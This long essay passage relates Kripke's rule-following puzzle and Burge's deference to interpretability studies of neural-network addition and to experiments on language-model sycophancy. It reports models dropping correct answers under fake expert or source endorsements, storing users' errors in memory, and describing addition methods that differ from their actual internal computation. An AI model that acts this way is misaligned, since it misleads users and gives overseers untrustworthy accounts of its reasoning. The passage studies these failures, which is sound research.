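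Of the 512 units in the multilayer perceptron, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines from a single dial. When the researchers replaced those units' activations with values from the formula, the network's accuracy stayed the same and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five dials from the final scores increased the loss sharply. Removing any other single frequency did no harm, and removing all the others together cut the loss by 70 per cent. Ten directions in the network's activity carry the sines and cosines for the five dials, and without them the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

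Nanda and colleagues showed that the network computes these products of sines and cosines. As later researchers pointed out, they didn't isolate exactly how it does so, and some of that detail remains open. Still, few claims about what happens inside a neural network have evidence this strong.

### What the circuit adds

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can ask the network all of them. After that, no operation like quus can match every answer so far and differ on a later question, because no questions remain. Researchers can therefore tell which function the network computes from its answers alone, without looking inside it.

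Looking inside the network shows how it computes the function. A table with 12,769 entries would give the same answers, and early in training the network did rely on memorised examples. For the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the five dials played no part. Over the next 8,000, removing the dials damaged the network's answers on those examples more and more, although with them in place the answers remained almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues could therefore see the network switching from memory to calculation while its answers on the training examples stayed the same and it was still doing badly on new sums.

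Studying the circuit would be even more informative if researchers could test the network only on numbers below 57. A network that computed quus would pass every test, but it would need some part that makes it behave differently once a number reaches 57, and researchers could look for that part. In this network, they would only have to check that all 113 numbers are in their proper places on the dials and that the later layers treat every angle the same way, without checking every pair of numbers.

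For this network, the appeal to smaller dispositions does answer the finiteness objection. But the sceptic can accept that the woman would say 125 and still argue that her answer might be wrong, given what she had meant before. He can likewise accept that the network will answer 17 to 50 + 80 and ask what makes 17 the correct answer for it.

### What a sceptic can still ask

He might start with the finding that the network did better when the researchers removed everything except the five dials. This makes the dials the network's rule and the rest noise only if the network is supposed to be adding. Someone who took the network's exact output as the standard would say that the original network follows its rule perfectly and that the cleaned-up version departs from it. Similarly, when a calculator breaks down and shows the wrong total, that counts as a malfunction because people made the calculator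 to add. Its wiring alone doesn't determine which of its states are breakdowns.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer is that training can give an internal state a function, and therefore a standard it can fail to meet. The sceptic will point out that training used only 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,800, and that many operations other than addition fit those pairs. A defender can reply that training selected a mechanism rather than a list of answers, and that this mechanism works the same way on pairs inside and outside the training set. That seems right to me about the mechanism, but this reply assumes that we should describe the mechanism's function in general terms, and the sceptic will ask for a reason to do so.

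We can also question whether to call the operation addition at all. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a network that learned to multiply modulo a prime number, and finds that it turns multiplication into addition. To see how this works, take the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3, which modulo 5 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. To multiply 2 by 4, we can add their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 3, and 2³ is 3 modulo 5. So a circuit that adds modulo 4 also multiplies these numbers modulo 5 if we relabel its inputs and outputs. Which operation it carries out depends on what the numerals stand for, and the circuit itself doesn't determine that.

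In the small network, the researchers decided what the numerals stood for. In a language model, the "17" used in sums also occurs in training text about seventeen eggs, the age of seventeen and the year 2017, so we couldn't swap the numerals in the sums without making these other uses nonsensical. This greatly narrows the possible interpretations, but partly through the model's relation to people who count eggs, so we have to look beyond the circuit for addition and perhaps beyond the model.

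Researchers who look for a rule and don't find one may have used the wrong mathematical tool. Earlier work on networks that do multiplication found that they seemed to use every frequency at once and had no clear procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* explains that this work used a tool suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out and the procedure became clear.

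Different circuits can also compute the same function. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some small transformers add modulo a prime by a method they called "Pizza", which differs from the "Clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had found. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings alone produced different circuits for the same task. This shouldn't worry defenders of the internal-computation criterion too much, because we think people who use an abacus have the same concept of addition as people who add in columns. But "the right procedure" then has to mean any procedure that is general enough, and defenders have to specify how general that is.

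### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and their method is less tidy. When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1.

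Claude's description correctly explains how to add, but it doesn't match what happened inside the model. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do the addition itself separately. This shows that we can't find out which procedure a model uses by asking it. It doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept, because people often can't say how they did something either.

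Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a single method in three older, medium-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent. All three models represented a number partly by its position on four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and partly by its position along a line. The circle of 2 separates odd numbers from even, and the circle of 10 gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix, because going around a circle while moving along a line traces a spiral.

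In GPT-J, the researchers could follow the calculation from layer to layer. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the end of the question. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in the question and then inserted the helix for the original number. This moved the model towards the original answer almost as strongly as inserting the complete internal state did. Removing the helix did roughly as much damage as removing the complete state.

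An "addition module" described by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, works in a similar way. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10 in parallel, getting 0, 4 and 4. Those results fit 4 and 24 as well as 14, so the module also needs other information. The helix has the same limit. Its four circles all return to their starting points after 100 steps, so 14 and 114 differ only in their position along the line.

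The researchers found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where the third digit begins. So what researchers learn about how a model adds small numbers may not hold for larger ones. But the change doesn't show that GPT-J means something like Kripke's quus by "plus", with 100 in place of 57. A person may also add two-digit numbers in her head and longer ones on paper, and still mean addition by "plus".

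Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and reached the opposite conclusion. They held that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that particular neurons carry out, and not with a definite algorithm. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 looks like a rule of thumb when studied by itself and like part of a dial when studied with its neighbours.

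Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. Their formulas for the most important neurons recovered about three quarters of the real neurons' performance. They also acknowledge that the helix may be one of several methods working together, and it seemed to matter least in Llama, the model that added best. So there is good evidence that these models use a general representation of numbers, but weaker evidence that they apply one general rule to it.

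### Numbers longer than those in training

If a model has learned the rule for addition, it should be able to add longer numbers too. Barman and colleagues trained several small and medium-sized open models on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at those lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
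|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Barman and colleagues think the models learned regularities that hold only within the range of their training. They compare the collapse with quus, which also agrees with addition up to a point and then gives wrong answers.

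The comparison goes further than Kripke's argument, which doesn't predict that anyone will get sums wrong. Kripke's problem would arise even for someone who added perfectly all her life, and a person who gets lost in a 35-digit sum may still mean addition. What the collapse shows depends on why it happens. Barman and colleagues expect a model that has the rule to get gradually worse as its memory or precision runs out, not to fail all at once. But a model could have a sound procedure for carrying and still fail suddenly if it couldn't identify the sixteenth digit's column.

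The fourth row of the table suggests this is part of the explanation. The column labels in that experiment showed the model which digits to line up but not how to carry, and they raised its accuracy on the longest numbers from 0 to 34 per cent. The authors acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate difficulty reading longer numbers from difficulty applying the rule to them.

The researchers also trained a probe to read digits from the activations of one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary training, the probe could read the last digit of each of the two numbers being added with 87 and 98 per cent accuracy. It could read the last digit of their sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised that figure to 84.8 per cent. Although the probe could now usually read the correct digit, the model solved only 27 per cent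 of sums that were one or two digits longer than those in training, and almost none that were three or four digits longer.

Telling models the rule did not make them follow it reliably. In another experiment, the researchers gave larger models complete instructions for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right but only 39 per cent of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero. The written steps were correct less often than the answers. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct set of steps. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a 0 in every column, so its steps led to 100,000, but it still gave the correct answer, 96,460.

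As with Claude's account of carrying the 1, Qwen must have reached the sum some other way than by the steps it wrote down. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an academic blog post from 2025, anticipated this problem. Teachers ask children to show their working because it reveals how they reached the answer, but a model's working is more output and may not reveal this. The post cites Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts every statement of a rule of logic and still won't draw the conclusion.

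The post also warns against holding models to a standard we don't apply to people. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2 per cent right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass her exam without being tested on the longer ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning and tools

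These experiments provide little evidence about what today's frontier models can do. Barman and colleagues tested open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters and turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning. They note that tools could extend the range over which models add correctly. Current frontier models can reason at length before answering, and with access to a computer they can write a line of code that adds numbers thousands of digits long without error.

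Extended reasoning brings a model closer to a person working with pencil and paper, provided that the written steps produce the answer. Anthropic found that when Claude computed the square root of 0.64, it internally computed the square root of 64 first, as its explanation said. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

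When a model adds by running code, there is less doubt about where the answer comes from, but the procedure for adding is now outside the model. A strict defender of the internal-computation criterion might say that only the computer adds. We don't hold people to this standard, since an accountant who does all her sums on a calculator still has the concept of addition. She knows when to add and when to multiply, what she is adding up, and that something has gone wrong if the total is smaller than one of the positive amounts in it.

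One of Barman and colleagues' experiments tests part of this knowledge. In one example, a woman gets *a* eggs each day, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest at a price of *d* each, and the model has to give a formula for her daily income, which is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 of 214 such problems. It then had to apply its formulas to new stories, and got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers but only 90 when the numbers had up to 13 digits. With a calculator, its score would have depended on whether it understood which operations the story called for, not on the length of the numbers.

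## Do models defer to experts or give way to anyone?

A model that drops a right answer as soon as a user objects is easy to correct, but it isn't deferring to experts. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*: the model agrees with a claim it would reject if the user hadn't made it. The pliable reciter seemed to defer only because everyone who corrected it knew what "sum" means. Real users are sometimes wrong about words, and a model that copies their mistakes isn't using words as competent speakers do.

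Suppose a model calls spiders insects. If it is disposed to use the word as competent speakers do, it should give way more readily to a biologist than to someone who is guessing. Once the biologist explains that insects have six legs, the model should also stop calling scorpions insects, even though she never mentioned them, and it should still get this right later. The correction also has to be about which animals count as insects, because the model can accept a corrected figure for the number of spider species without changing how it uses any word. The correction can come from any competent speaker, with or without credentials.

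### Experts, friends and strangers

Several experiments from 2026 varied whose opinion a model received. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave eleven open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Under each question they added one line saying, for example, that a professor thinks the answer is B. The endorser had one of four ranks and supported either the right answer or a wrong one. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

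The models generally moved further towards the endorsed answer when the rank was higher. The clearest case was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, which on its own answered 54.3 per cent of one set of medical exam questions correctly. Its accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Endorser | Supports the right answer | Supports a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
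| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell to 18.7 per cent. Accuracy also fell when a first-year student supported the right answer, as if a novice's support were evidence against it. So this model doesn't defer to everyone. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it reason first, so a reasoning model might follow the physician less in normal use. They tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

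*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared how much language models are influenced by experts, friends and other language models. Four models answered 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. In one experiment, the prompt reported that up to nine experts, friends or language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. When all nine were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer to 36.5 per cent of the reading questions if the nine were experts and 16.0 per cent if they were language models. Friends had about as little influence as language models.

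In their other experiment, the researchers told the model being tested that a person and a language model disagreed, then checked whether it changed the answer it had given on its own. Among the answers that changed, the odds that the model moved towards the person were 14 times higher for an expert than for a friend. On the reading questions, the models changed 7.1 per cent of their answers when the person was an expert and 4.1 per cent when the person was a friend. Given the direction of these changes, they switched to the expert's side in about 6.5 per cent of trials and to the friend's side in about 1.6 per cent. The expert opposed the model's original answer in only half the trials, so the model switched to the expert's side in about 13 per cent of the trials where it could have.

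People follow labels of expertise too. Psychologists found in the 1950s that a message persuades people more if they believe it comes from an expert. Burge's patient accepts what his doctor says about arthritis because she is a doctor and he can't check it himself. Relying on a label therefore doesn't rule out deference. But a doctor's title normally reflects years of training, whereas the "experts" in Bajaj and Tiganj's first experiment were words in a prompt and no more reliable than a coin toss.

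Whether a model should give way also depends on what other evidence it has. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, they told it that another AI assistant disagreed, without giving reasons. In some trials they added that this assistant specialised in the subject. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 per cent of its correct answers when the assistant was described as a specialist and 10.0 per cent when it was not.

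Tang and Lin then asked whether these changes fixed more errors than they created. Suppose a fraction *a* of a model's answers is right at first, and it changes right answers at a rate *h* and wrong ones at a rate *b*. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For example, a model with 90 right answers out of 100 loses nine of them if it changes 10 per cent of its right answers. It has only ten wrong answers, so it must fix nine of those to break even. None of the five models was selective enough, and their accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss, and it hardly ever changed an answer.

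This doesn't show that models would do badly by deferring to real specialists. The imaginary specialist always contradicted the model, so if the model was right 90 per cent of the time, the specialist was right only 10 per cent. The models' mistake was to abandon answers they could have checked against the passage.

The models responded to more than the specialist's title. When the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4 per cent of its answers instead of 7.8 per cent. When the prompt mentioned a track record, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 9.0 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent. This is some evidence that the models weigh how reliable a source is, as deference requires, although their only information about reliability came from the prompt.

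All three studies test how models answer questions, mostly factual ones, rather than how they use words. In one of Mammen and colleagues' problems, a car drives towards a tower and the model must calculate when the car will arrive. A model that adopts a professor's wrong answer has deferred to him about the calculation, but its words "car" and "tower" still apply to the same things. Burge's patient, by contrast, changed his mind about which ailments count as arthritis. One kind of deference can occur without the other, since a man might follow all his doctor's advice about treatment and still insist on calling the pain in his thigh arthritis.

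### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

Experiments with redefined words come closer to what the deference criterion requires. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave new meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. One prompt, for example, said that the word for "programmer" means "apple". Overall, 75 per cent of the translations used the new meaning, and 64 per cent did even when the sentence suited the old meaning, for example because it was about employment. Rates ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98 per cent for Gemma-3-27B.

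Some recent frontier models reliably follow definitions given in the prompt. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt redefined a word or symbol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0 per cent. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time.

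Models can also work out what follows from a definition. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked models whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong without the definition and right with it, so it applied the definition to a case the definition didn't mention. But in real contracts, supplying the definition fixed only about half of the models' errors.

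Even small words such as "not" can be redefined. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes tests in which models had to follow one of several technical accounts of negation. Two weaker models did well where all the accounts gave the same answer, but their performance collapsed where the accounts differed, apparently because they were relying on their default understanding of "not". A test of correction therefore has to include cases where the old and new uses of a word give different answers.

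The translation experiment also shows how readily models accept a definition that no competent speaker would endorse. Even when the prompt told them to rely on their knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, 60 per cent of the translations used the new meaning. The overall figure fell from 75 to 57 per cent when the prompt used the weaker wording that a word "may mean" something. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 became better at ignoring the definition when told to, but two Qwen models adopted the new meaning almost every time.

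If the models took the prompt as information about Mandarin, they gave way to an obvious mistake. But they may have treated it as a stipulation, as people treat definitions in a contract. A lawyer can accept that "Trademarks" covers only the listed names without changing her mind about what the word means in English. Burge's patient, by contrast, changes his mind about what "arthritis" applies to because he thinks his old use was wrong. We can't tell from the translation of one sentence whether the models took the prompt as information or as a stipulation.

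Deferential speakers, like Putnam's buyers of gold, also have to realise when they need help. Wu and Xiao tested whether models show doubt when a definition is missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44 per cent of questions about redefined common words wrong, and its stated confidence predicted those errors no better than chance. The errors themselves are hardly surprising, since nobody had explained the new meanings and a person might miss them too, but a model that is just as confident when it is wrong is unlikely to ask for help.

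The old meaning can also persist alongside the new one. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, defined "doctor" as "forest" and measured how strongly models preferred "forest" to "hospital" as a related word. For comparison, he gave the same definition to a word with few associations, such as "class". On average, familiar associations weakened the preference for the new meaning in all eleven model settings. In the "doctor" example the model still strongly favoured "forest", so the interference didn't change its answer. People also find it hard to suppress a familiar meaning, for instance when they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

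None of these redefinition studies varied the expertise of the person who supplied the meaning. A direct test of deference would have a rheumatologist correct a model's use of "arthritis" in one conversation and a confused patient offer a mistaken correction in another. Researchers would then ask the model about ailments that neither person had mentioned. A model that deferred to competent speakers would apply the rheumatologist's correction to these ailments and reject the patient's.

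### How long a correction lasts

A single sentence can undo some redefinitions. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairs of words, the average probability of the redefined word (here, "letter") rose from 0 to 59 per cent. But when an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, the model again gave "mouse" the higher probability.

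That may not be a mistake, because the instruction covered only the word "letter" and didn't forbid "mouse". But the model's preference also flipped when the sentence in between implied the opposite redefinition. A deferential speaker should pay attention to how others use a word, but she would normally give an explicit explanation more weight than one odd sentence from an unidentified speaker.

Traces of a mistake can also remain after a correction. In an example from *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. When the user explains that it is an engineering review of a failed launch, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation. In the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 50.0 per cent of tasks when the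 clarification came first and 42.8 per cent when the ambiguous request came first. The same model graded the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

A correction normally disappears when the conversation ends, even if the model applied it perfectly. Butlin's chatbot used "tattoo" properly from then on, which suggests that the change should last. But the criterion requires a disposition to accept correction, and the model's weights could give it that disposition in every new conversation. A patient with amnesia might wake up every day believing that he has arthritis in his thigh. If his doctor corrects him each time and he then uses "arthritis" properly until he falls asleep, it would be odd to deny that he defers to her just because he forgets. By the same reasoning, a correction that lasts for only one conversation can count, provided that the model applies it properly until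 the conversation ends.

Some systems do keep corrections by letting the model write notes that it can read in later conversations, but the notes preserve mistakes too. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models with such notes. In one example, a user insists that it is never right to throw belongings away. The model saves this as a preference, and in a new conversation it advises someone else's client to catalogue and keep everything.

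Models relied on a claim in later answers in 68.1 per cent of runs when they had saved it, compared with 35.6 per cent when they hadn't. This may be partly because models save the claims they were already more likely to rely on. More recent models did much better. GPT-6-Sol's rate was 13 to 15 per cent, depending on the software around it, while GPT-5.5's was 53 to 71 per cent.

In 38.8 per cent of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. This is a particular problem for deference, because a model that has stored a definition without its source has no basis for deciding whether to prefer a biologist's later explanation. Editing the note worked better than correcting the model in conversation.

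A lasting correction also has to apply to the right new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to call spiders insects should still call beetles insects. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores corrections for AI agents. Its success rate fell from 67.4 per cent in the original environment to 52.6 per cent in a new one. On tasks that looked like the old ones but needed a different response, using a stored correction did harm in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.6 per cent for a rival system.

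### When the model is the better judge

Deference to experts makes most sense when they know more than the model, and in some fields they no longer always do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when consulted, the physicists who had set those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. If Astra had deferred to the original solutions, it would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

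For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that existing benchmarks had marked wrong. In three benchmarks based on published exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 cases reviewed were due to faults in the question, the official solution or the marking.

Like Burge's sofa sceptic, Astra would fail a test that penalised every refusal of correction. But in both studies physicists, not Astra, settled whether its answers were correct. They did this by rechecking the problems, and their corrections didn't depend on anyone's rank.

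The disputes were also mostly about results rather than what the terms meant. A better calculation couldn't settle the questions of meaning. Two of Chandra and colleagues' problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted answers under each convention the models had used. Similarly, a model can be better than doctors at detecting arthritis without having any special authority over what "arthritis" means.

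Models may still influence what words mean, as Liapis and Panagopoulos argue in *Technohybridism* (2026). If Putnam and Burge are right that meaning depends partly on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can change meanings. The paper cites estimates that language models helped write at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and, by the end of that year, about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases. It also cites a study which found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in people's unscripted speech. Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge that these findings concern who produces text and which words people choose, and don't yet show that any word has changed its meaning.

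Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that model outputs have no authority of their own, and that a new use of a word becomes a norm only if people and institutions take it up. Suppose chatbots began to call some pains in the thigh "arthritis". By the deference criterion, they would be misusing the word. If doctors and dictionary editors then adopted the wider use, their acceptance would make the same sentences correct, as they are in Burge's second community.

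It may become hard to tell whose usage a model is following, because developers train new models on text that older models helped to write. A model that matches the usage in its training data may then partly be matching other models, so its agreement with that text is weaker evidence that it agrees with competent speakers.

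## What happens inside a model when it accepts a correction

A model that drops an answer after a correction might have changed its view, or it might only be deferring to the user. The reply is the same either way. The difference has to be in the model's activations, since a conversation doesn't change the weights.

The model in the earlier example calls spiders insects. After a biologist explains that insects have six legs, it answers that spiders aren't insects. At least three hypotheses could explain the change.

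The *override* hypothesis is that the model still computes its old answer but replaces it with the biologist's before replying. If this is right, researchers should be able to find the old answer inside the model, or some sign that the model rejects the new one. Disabling the components that replace the old answer should restore it.

On the *updating* hypothesis, the model treats the biologist's remark as evidence and weighs it against what it learned in training. A more reliable source should then influence it more. The components that let the model accept a biologist's correction should also let it accept a confused user's mistake.

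The *reshaping* hypothesis is that the remark changes how the model represents the word "insect" for the rest of the conversation. If so, every later use of the word should change too. For example, the model should correctly classify scorpions and count the insects in a list.

These hypotheses are compatible. A model might update on what a word means by reshaping its representation of the word, or override its answer under one kind of pressure and update under another. Most of the relevant experiments use false corrections, because it is easiest to show that a model has abandoned an answer when it first answered correctly.

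### Separating sources from users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a model defers to a source and to a user through the same internal mechanism. They gave eight models trivia questions to answer in their own words. Some prompts included a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, this note changed 45 to 88 per cent of the answers that were right without it. In the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, it changed only 0.6 per cent. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed fewer answers than the note did.

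In other prompts, a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed the same wrong answer. GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers rose 34.5 percentage points above normal with the source's note, but fell slightly below normal with the user's endorsement. Qwen3.5 responded almost as strongly to the user as to the source, so its behaviour alone gave little reason to think it treated them differently.

The researchers then looked for a direction in the open models' activations that corresponded to each kind of endorsement. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activations over prompts with no endorsement (μ_N), prompts with the source's endorsement (μ_S) and prompts with the user's (μ_U). The differences between these averages give the two directions:

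v_source = (μ_S − μ_N) / ‖μ_S − μ_N‖

v_user = (μ_U − μ_N) / ‖μ_U − μ_N‖.

Dividing by the length makes each direction one unit long. To remove a direction *v* from an activation *h*, they computed

h′ = h − α(h·v)v.

The product *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. When α = 1, the subtraction removes all of *h*'s component along *v*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

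If a model used a single route for all agreement, removing either direction should have much the same effect on both kinds of prompt. It didn't. The share of wrong answers that followed the endorsement changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
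| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

As a control, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona changed these figures by less than 3 points. The separation is least clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

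The two directions are also nearly parallel, with an angle of roughly 8 to 26 degrees between them. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the directions share a large component, which represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and differ in a small component that depends on who endorsed it. They acknowledge that they didn't isolate the shared component.

A further experiment tested the part of the activations that differs between the source and user versions. The researchers averaged the activations over the words of the endorsement, removed what the two versions had in common, and added or subtracted the remaining difference without changing the prompt. Shifting a source's endorsement towards the user's removed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap in agreement between the two, and shifting the user's endorsement towards a source's made models agree more with the user. The shifts worked in all three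 models in the table, on questions that the researchers hadn't used to find the difference.

Two open models didn't fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 65.9 points, but removing the assistant direction reduced it by 70.1, so the effect may have had little to do with sources. Gemma-4 followed the verified source on 62.9 per cent of the questions it had got right. The researchers could tell from its activations whether an endorsement was present, but changing the direction they had fitted to endorsements by sources had no reliable effect on its answers, so they couldn't show that the model used this information.

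These results show that some models distinguish claims by who made them, and that this affects their answers. They don't show what happens to the old answer. In Qwen3.5, the researchers removed the direction at layer 5, near the start of the network, so the right answer may have come back either because the model had kept it all along or because the later layers worked as if there had been no note.

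### Does the old answer survive?

Researchers often use the *logit lens* to follow an answer through the layers. The last step of a language model turns the final layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When a user said "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average. In the first ten layers, Llama-3.1-8B did not clearly favour either the right answer or the user's. It began to favour the user's answer at around layer 16, and clearly favoured it by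 about layer 19.

Wang and colleagues found that when the user had stated an opinion, Llama did not strongly prefer the right answer at any layer. On this evidence, the opinion kept the right answer from emerging, whereas "overridden" suggests that the model first settled on that answer and then gave it up.

The logit lens can't settle this, because it only detects information already in a form the model could output. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) therefore intervened on the same Llama model. They gave it a question that it answered correctly, then the same question with an opinion added, which it got wrong. They copied the activations at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. If copying a layer's activations restored the right answer, the opinion must already have affected the activations at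 that layer.

Any change of answer involves some change inside the model, so the researchers needed a control. They swapped the letters of two options, say B and D, without adding an opinion, which gave the model a good reason to change its letter. In this control, copying the activations had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. When the user gave an opinion, copying began to have an effect at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore taken effect several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and it biased what the model retrieved.

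In Llama, a few attention heads in the early layers transmitted the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues removed most of the model's sycophancy by disabling them, and accuracy on questions without an opinion hardly fell. In the other two models they studied, more heads were involved. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user named it, so these heads weren't just copying the user's words.

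When the user simply asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the others represented the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This is closer to override than anything that happened when the user proposed an answer. The user's doubt contained no alternative for the model to retrieve, so the model had to move away from what it had already said.

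### Does the model notice the error?

A model might fail to retrieve the right answer and still detect that the user's answer is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that this happens. He ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users' correct and incorrect opinions. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

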